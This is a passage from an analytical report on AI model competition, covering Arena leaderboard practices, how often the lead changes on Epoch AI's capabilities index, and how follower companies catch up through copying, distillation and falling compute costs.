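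Arena's ratings have their own problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined data on two million votes and 243 models, found that Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

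Testing many versions raises the published rating even if all are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points. With margins of about 20 points either way, identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference is not unusual. A developer that could hide the lower score would still benefit from the difference. With 27 equally good versions and the same margins, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the model's true rating, which is half of Stanford's gap between the two countries.

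LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and notes that it fades as new votes come in. The organisation, now called Arena, also objected to the claim in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing could add 100 points. This objection is convincing, because the number came from a simulation and depends on how much the simulated versions differ. LMArena's reply that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error does not answer the paper's criticism, because that overlap is what lets a developer pick the luckier score.

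Choosing a version that visitors really do prefer is less of a problem if the public gets that version, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one it entered in Arena. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena had to add the released version separately.

Unequal access to Arena's data may also have helped the closed American models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real ranking could be quite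 different.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to frequently shown models to correct for uneven vote counts. In September 2025, it added a "preliminary" label for models it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in, which addresses much of the luck in the first rating.

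Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither rule. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

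## How often does the lead change hands?

As Moonshot has tried to catch up, the best models have kept improving and the company in the lead has kept changing. GPT-4 was the best model on the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, no model since has held the lead for 100 days.

### Time at the top

A model's time at the top is the number of days from when it takes first place on an index until another model replaces it. Epoch AI calculated this for every ECI leader up to June 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. The median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

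GPT-4's long lead may be less unusual than it looks. The public index leaves out models from before 2023, so an earlier model could have led for just as long, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, also scores only 0.2 points below GPT-4 in the September 2026 data. If it had scored slightly higher, GPT-4's lead would have ended early, although OpenAI would still have had the top model.

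We can extend the record to December 2026, but less precisely, because the newest scores come from later versions of the scale. In the September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it in July, but no model passed it until Claude Fable 5.1 did on 1 September. That 84-day lead was the longest since o1's. Claude Fable 5.1 led for two days, until GPT-6 Astra came out. GPT-6 Astra led for 67 days, though by October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November and probably still held it in early December, unless GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it.

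With these leads added, the median is still seven weeks (49 days). Leads show no clear sign of getting shorter. The median was 55 days for the first nine after GPT-4's and 48 days for the next ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How big does a lead have to be?

Epoch AI counts any rise in the central score as a change of leader, however small. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 on the live index, and the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken the top spot for the first time since 2024. But in the August scores behind Epoch AI's record, GPT-5.5 Pro never lost first place, leading by 161.29 to 161.00. In the data of 1 September, Claude Fable 5 is ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71, although neither model had changed.

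These differences are much smaller than the margins of error. In the August version, the 90% margins ran from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5. The September margins are narrower, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, Claude Fable 5 still has only about a 60% chance of really being the better model on this scale.

If we count a new leader only when its whole margin is above the old leader's, the number of new leaders after GPT-4 in the September data falls from 17 to six: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-4's lead grows to a year and a half, because none of the first four of the original 17 clearly beat it. The next five leads lasted between 96 and 120 days, with a median of 107. By the end of August 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was almost six months old and no model had clearly beaten it.

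This rule is stricter than a proper test of the difference between two scores, so the time between clear changes of leader is probably somewhere between seven weeks and three and a half months. The frontier gains about four points in 107 days, roughly the gap needed to separate two models' margins of error. A more precise index would show clear changes of leader more often, even if companies released the same models.

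Which model leads can also depend on the index. GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1 on ECI, but the two tied on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. Astra cost $3.26 a task on that index and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a buyer could reasonably have ranked Astra first.

### Counting by company

When GPT-5 replaced o3-pro at the top in August 2025, OpenAI kept the lead. In eight of the 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, one OpenAI model replaced another, so only nine moved the lead between companies. The table below uses the September data up to August 2026 and the later reports after that.

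| Company | Took the lead | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
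| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 26 by 5 December | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The field looks much less open this way. Only three companies have led since GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI led for 1,081 of those 1,362 days, or 79%. Anthropic led for 17% and Google for 3%. If GPT-4's own lead is excluded, the median lead rises from 49 days to 78. No OpenAI rival has yet led for three months at a stretch, and Google's two leads lasted about three weeks each. Release timing explains some of this, since OpenAI had announced o3 three months before Google took one of those leads, which it then lost to o3.

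The balance has shifted towards Anthropic since June 2026, and it led for 112 of the 179 days to 5 December. But that count depends heavily on how Claude Fable 5 ranks against GPT-5.5 Pro, and their scores are close. With the August scores, OpenAI's lead from December 2025 would have lasted 264 days, until September, and Anthropic's summer lead would shrink to two days, held by Claude Fable 5.1.

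Which products are counted also matters. Four of OpenAI's leading models since October 2025 were Pro versions, which are slower and more expensive than its standard ones. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points and the standard GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points. Without Pro models, OpenAI would still have retaken first place from Google in December 2025, but by a quarter of a point instead of two points.

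### A more crowded frontier

If many models are close to the best one, even a modest improvement can put a different model at the top. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, averaged over eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

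Some of the narrowing between first and 10th place would happen even if no company caught up with another. As more models join a ranking, the one in 10th place tends to be closer to the leader, because 10th place is in the top 10% of 100 models but the top 2.5% of 400. A company can also fill several of the top places with versions of the same model.

To deal with the repeated versions, Raman and colleagues count companies instead of models. The number of companies with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold. A model 100 points behind the leader still wins more than a third of their contests.

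The ECI provides a check that doesn't depend on visitors' votes. In the September data, the 10th-best model was 7.4 points behind the leader on 1 July 2024 and 5.4 points behind on 1 September 2026. The gap to the 20th fell from 10.5 points to 7.4. Both gaps shrank by a little under 30%, so the frontier got more crowded, but only about half as much as Arena's ratings suggest. Most of the change at 10th place had happened by September 2025, when the gap was 5.6 points.

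Customers have spread out too. Raman and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and calculated an "effective number" of companies from their shares of the tokens processed:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The effective number of companies on OpenRouter, a count that reflects how evenly they share its traffic, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Four companies with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. The rise is weak evidence about what most users choose, because OpenRouter handles only part of the market and software picks the model for some of its traffic.

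### Do companies improve most where they are behind?

For 12 developers, Raman and colleagues also examined 106 occasions when a new model replaced the developer's highest-rated one. They measured how far the old model had been behind the best rival in each category, and how much the new model improved on it. In simplified form, they estimated

improvement = usual gain + general gain that quarter + 0.48 × gap

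The usual gain is calculated separately for each developer and category, and the general gain for each category and quarter. A gap 10 points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and in both 2025 and 2026, though it was much stronger in 2026.

Rating errors alone could produce a result like this. Suppose Arena underrates an old model by 10 points in mathematics. Its measured gap to the best rival is then 10 points too large, and if its successor is rated accurately, the measured improvement is also 10 points too large. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually low measurement to be followed by a more normal one.

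To see how large the effect was, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 contests from Arena into two halves and rated the same models separately on each half. No model can improve between two halves of the same data, so any apparent catching up must come from noise. They found a slope of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of the 0.48 in the main result. The contests covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but voting noise seems much too small to explain the whole relationship, and the main estimate already includes a correction for it.

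The check can't rule out luck in training. A company might release a model that really is worse at mathematics than its usual standard, then return to its normal level with the next one, whatever its rivals do. Consistent with this, when Raman and colleagues separated the two parts of the gap, an old model that was 10 points weaker was associated with about 6.4 points more improvement, while a stronger rival made no detectable difference. Companies seem to fix their own weak spots, which isn't quite the same as responding to a competitor. The method probably also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it compares each company with its own average over only about nine releases.

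Raman and colleagues avoid claiming that leaderboards cause companies to converge. Competition and technology changed together over these years, and nobody can observe the same companies without public rankings. Followers could also have improved for other reasons, such as cheaper computing or shared research.

The study includes a mathematical model of what it would take for the gaps to disappear. In it, companies spend money to improve in several categories and try to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. All gaps shrink towards zero if extra investment brings ever smaller gains, and if improvement is concentrated where the gaps are:

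sum of (gap × improvement) ≥ β × sum of (gap²)

Here β is a fixed number above zero. With one follower, one category and a β of 0.1, a follower 100 points behind has to gain at least 10 points in the next period. But if the leader also gains 10 points every period, the follower can meet this requirement and stay 100 points behind for ever. The gap closes only because diminishing returns eventually slow the leader.

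The model also limits how much a company will spend in each period, because winning every comparison has a fixed value. Real AI companies have kept raising their spending, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024. The ECI does not yet show the slowdown that the proof requires, so the result is better read as describing the conditions for convergence than as a forecast.

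### Smaller gaps, similar lags

The backward lag is the gap divided by the frontier's pace, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a shorter lag. If a gap of 60 points and a pace of 15 points a month both halve, the lag is still four months.

Arena's ratings could show this pattern even if the models kept improving at the same speed. As visitors find it harder to tell good replies apart, the rating gaps between models narrow and the top rating rises more slowly.

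Between September 2025 and September 2026, the 10th-best model's gap on the ECI fell from 5.6 points to 5.4, while its backward lag grew from about five months to about six. Both changes are small, but anyone looking only at the gap would have concluded that the 10th-best model was slightly closer to the frontier.

Crowding also helps explain why different companies can lead in different fields at the same time. We can think of a model's score in a field as its company's overall level plus that company's strength or weakness in that field. A company that is far ahead overall leads in nearly every field, but when overall levels are close, the leader in each field depends on these strengths and weaknesses.

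Some of those strengths last. Raman and colleagues subtracted each company's overall level and each category's average from the ratings. In 29 of 104 combinations of company and category, the remainder was positive in every quarter or negative in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tend to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tend to be relatively strong at following instructions. These strengths and weaknesses are relative to each company's own average, so Google's models could still be better at mathematics than any other company's.

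GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering, so a swing of only five points was enough to split the lead. If Astra had been ten points ahead overall, the same swing would have left it first in both.

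## How do followers catch up?

Companies can be close to the frontier despite spending very different amounts on compute, the computation needed to train, test and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) combined. To stay within a few months of the leaders on a much smaller budget, a follower has to get far more out of each unit of compute than they do.

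A follower can copy the leaders' ideas, train on their models' answers, wait for the cost of reaching a given level to fall, or try to invent better methods first. Epoch AI judges each of these by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, a trick that makes everyone's compute four times as productive leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

### Copying ideas

Ideas spread when researchers publish papers, gossip and change jobs. Sometimes other companies only need to hear that something works to know where to put their effort.

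In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs had. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline, and published the full details on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own version, which it had developed from the outline in about seven months. Epoch AI, reading the numbers off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2%. RoseTTAFold also used about half as much compute. The outline was therefore enough for the academics to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but they hadn't matched it by the time DeepMind published the details.

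The best-known case among language models began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Researchers had long suspected that reasoning at length would improve models' answers. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release showed the approach could work at scale, and that competitors redirected their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview.

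Those four months don't show how long the copying took, because DeepSeek could have started before September and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Leaders also copy each other. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, which is hearsay but plausible.

R1 seems to have taken much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the extra training in reasoning. If the extra training had used as much compute as GPT-4o itself, o1's total would double, to about 20 times R1's. R1 also scored slightly lower than o1 on the ECI, so DeepSeek came close to matching o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

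It's also unclear how much of the saving came from copying the idea. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. DeepSeek may have trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but the web also contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing, which could have ended up in V3's training data by accident.

Copying probably helps poor companies less than these cases suggest, because the leaders can copy too. Meta reportedly set up engineering war rooms to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Followers that publish their methods and weights are especially easy to copy. Researchers also move in both directions, and richer companies can pay them more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

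Even a perfect copy takes time to train. If a training run lasts three months, the frontier rises by about 3.5 ECI points before the follower's model is ready. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying gave them finished recipes.

Ideas still spread faster in AI than in some other industries. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten manufacturing know-how. This difference helps explain why an AI company can rarely keep a method to itself for long. But followers also lack compute, which depends on chips made with those same machines.

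### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

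| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of R1's ability on these tests with about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, though it needs nearly as much calculation per token. The smallest does well only on MATH, the easiest of the three. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

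To measure how much compute distillation saved, Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, an ordinary model would need to match the students' scores. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The large gap suggests that distillation saves much more compute for some skills than for others, so neither number is a good guide to general ability.

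The evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests they have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

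The mini models look less impressive on the ECI. GPT-5.4 Mini scores 7.2 points below GPT-5.4, which is about six months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI has full access to the teacher model, yet this gap is about as large as the one between Kimi K2.6 and the frontier. A follower can narrow the gap by using a larger student model, but that takes more compute.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, the follower would still face an effective gap of 2.5 times.

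Unlike copying, distillation clearly favours followers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A company that distils its own model has to pay to train the teacher as well as the student, while a company that distils a rival's model pays only for the student and the rival's answers. The leader can't get the same benefit at the frontier, because it has no stronger public model to learn from.

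A distilled model that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it overall, although a company could combine the strengths of several teachers or train the model further. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning well in many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A follower therefore still has to build that training system and pay to run it.

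### Accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

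If an exchange with Claude averages 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected roughly 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples for the Qwen students came to about 4 billion. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens seem too few to explain much of its progress, unless it also had data that Anthropic didn't detect or that came from other companies' models.

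Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that's right, a leader's release can start helping a follower within a day.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro in April, so the July exchanges can't have contributed to that model's scores.

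Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. This would be a problem for testing as well as training, because anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service during that time would need to check that Kimi had produced the answers. Testers who ran the downloaded weights themselves would not have this problem.

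The White House's Michael Kratsios has made a similar claim, accusing Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. That was enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and use them late in training, but not enough for it to shape most of a model that took months to build. Anthropic's September report mainly describes campaigns against its Opus models. At the end of September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

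China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the claim that the companies used fake accounts to do it.

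Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) raised a better objection, pointing to the lack of evidence for distillation in Kimi K3. Some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Anthropic has since published more detail, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even if Anthropic's counts are all right, they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the disclosures as a whole.

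The one direct measurement of what the data is worth comes from Anthropic, which trained students on the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers. As 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The full reasoning led to about 30% fewer failures than the summaries did. The summaries were still enough for a fairly strong result, but the comparison doesn't show how the student would have done without Claude's help.

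Leaders can make distillation harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. What remains may still be enough to be useful. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would total 230 billion tokens, and a cut of 90% to 99% would leave between 2.3 and 23 billion. DeepSeek used 4 billion for the Qwen students. A company that wants broad ability would probably need more data, but it could get it from a less well defended model.

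### The falling cost of an old level

A follower can also catch up with an old frontier model by waiting, because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance. The highest prominent estimate of this rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual fall at 16-fold to 60-fold, based on models from 2023 to 2025.

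MIRI took a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, such as 40, and listed the models that reached it in order of release. It kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the annual fall in compute for that score. MIRI repeated this for a series of scores five points apart and combined the slopes.

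The compute needed to reach a given score fell at very different rates depending on the score. It fell 9-fold a year for a score of 20, 16-fold for 40 and about 30,000-fold for 45. MIRI's median is 16-fold a year. Its average, which gives more weight to the score levels it trusts more, is 57-fold, or about 60.

A critic replying to the post argued that inefficient models had inflated these numbers. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and many people believe that xAI used a huge amount of compute to make up for weaker methods. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by MIRI's estimate. The drop was that large because Grok 3 had been so inefficient, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week.

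MIRI reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models the critic had named. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim that these models were driving the results. But without Grok 3, the slope at level 45 is still over 3,000-fold a year. The data for that level covers less than seven months, and converting such a short period to an annual rate greatly magnifies any error. Without that level, the weighted average falls to about 25 and the median hardly changes.

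R1 and o1 show how easily this happens. A tenfold reduction in compute over the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 works out at more than 600-fold a year, but the tenfold figure relies on a speculative estimate of o1's compute.

Other problems push the estimate up too. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but MIRI left it out because it had no good compute figure for it. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, but the method counts only training compute. MIRI's overall guess of a 20-fold annual fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, seems more defensible than the 60 in the title. The critic and MIRI ended up with similar forecasts for the year to September 2026, about 13-fold and 20-fold.

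Estimates of how fast methods improve at the frontier are usually lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply annual gains of about threefold to fourfold, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's more recent best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The estimates measure different things. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done falls. Frontier efficiency is how much more capable a model a company can build with the same compute by using better methods. We can't observe frontier efficiency directly, because it depends on what an older method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. Catch-up should be faster, since followers can distil existing models and already know the goal is reachable.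 But some of the lower estimates cover only pre-training, so part of the difference between estimates comes from what the analysts counted.

Better methods also look more important when the performance target is harder, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image recognition. An old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, while early models can reach an easy one through scaling alone.

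We can use these rates to estimate how long a poorer company would have to wait. Suppose the leader has R times as much training compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of e each year. The follower can afford the leader's old level once the cost has fallen by a factor of R, which takes

years of delay = log(R) / log(e)

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the delay would be:

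| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI, without the level at 45 | 25-fold | 9 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 20 months |

Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI, but we can't determine from this lag which rate is right. The lag fits the highest estimate if the tenfold gap in companies' total compute also applies to their largest training runs, but the gap between those runs may be smaller. If it were fourfold, Epoch AI's tenfold rate would also give a delay of about seven months.

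More efficient methods don't by themselves help followers catch up, because the leader can use the same methods with ten times the compute. By the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader has usually moved on. The formula gives a steady delay if the compute gap stays the same and the compute needed to reach a given level keeps falling at the same rate. A follower gains ground only if it gets more compute or if the compute it needs falls faster than the leader's, as it can when the follower distils the leader's models.

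### Getting past the leader

None of these routes alone is enough for a follower to overtake the leader. To do that, the follower needs better methods than the leader's, or enough compute to get further with the same methods.

Poorer companies may well find better methods, because they have to be efficient and can take risks on a small training run that a leader might avoid on a very expensive one. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long inputs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Both were real advances, and DeepSeek published them, so its richer rivals could use them too.

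Epoch AI thinks richer companies are more likely to innovate faster, because testing a new method takes a lot of compute. Some methods also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. In experiments Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A rich company that can do larger training runs would therefore gain more from such a method than a poor one, even if both adopted it at the same time.

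OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Companies with plenty of compute made these inventions first, though Epoch AI admits that the inventions might not have needed that much.

OpenAI is the best example of a follower overtaking a leader. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead in language models. Copying was essential, but OpenAI also pursued the idea harder than Google did, training ever larger models. Today's followers would find this hard to repeat without far more compute, because the leaders are already scaling up their best ideas. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that caught up with the frontier in 2024, came from Meta, which could afford to train it on an enormous amount of compute.

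## What separates catching up from keeping pace?

Meta caught up with the frontier but then failed to keep pace. Llama 3.1 405B was one ECI point and 33 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. Llama 4 Maverick, released nine months later, was 11.6 points and 206 days behind. Maverick scored about four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, but the frontier had risen by almost fifteen.

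DeepSeek's record is similar. R1 was 34 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and V4 Pro was 260 days behind in April 2026. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's success to how quickly DeepSeek pivoted to reasoning models, and describes Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. A company can add reasoning to its models only once, but it can improve its data and algorithms for every new model, as long as it pays for that work each time.

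### A level and a rate

To catch up with a particular model, a follower has to reach a fixed score only once, and nothing the leader does later can undo that. To keep pace, the follower has to go on improving about as fast as the frontier did, with every new generation of models.

The formula for the backward lag makes this exact. If we treat the frontier's and the follower's scores as smooth curves, differentiating it gives

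change in lag = 1 − (follower's pace now) / (frontier's pace when it passed the follower's present level)

If the frontier gained 14 points a year at that time, a follower that now gains 14 points a year keeps a constant lag. A follower that gains seven falls another six months behind each year, and one that gains 28 closes a six-month lag in six months.

Measuring a company's pace takes at least two releases, so one launch can't show whether the company is keeping up. Kimi K3's preliminary score was on the existing trend for Chinese models, although Axios wrote that K3 had reset the AI race overnight. scaling01 fitted trend lines to each developer's releases and put Moonshot's pace at 13.8 ECI points a year, almost the same as OpenAI's 14.3. Z.ai's was 16.2 and Anthropic's was 25, or 18.1 without an estimated score for Mythos Preview. By these figures, Moonshot was keeping pace with OpenAI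 but not with Anthropic.

### xAI and Moonshot

In July 2025, xAI looked much closer to the frontier than Moonshot. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Grok 4 scores 146.9, which is 0.6 points below the best model at the time. Kimi K2, released three days later, scores 140.6, which is 6.9 points below.

Nine months later, in April 2026, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, which scores 149.2, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0. On these figures, xAI gained 2.3 points and Moonshot 10.4, while the frontier gained 11.0. xAI appears to have almost stopped improving.

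That is unfair to xAI, because Grok 4.3 Beta wasn't its best model. Grok 4.20, from February 2026, scores 152.1, so xAI had gained 5.2 points. Grok 4.20 was 91 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 84 days for Grok 4, so xAI's lag had hardly changed. Its score gap had grown from 0.6 points to 4.1 because the frontier had barely moved in the months before Grok 4 and was rising quickly before Grok 4.20. The estimate is also uncertain, since Grok 4.20's lag could be anywhere from 68 to 194 days within the margin of error, and the model's score was two points higher in Epoch AI's August version.

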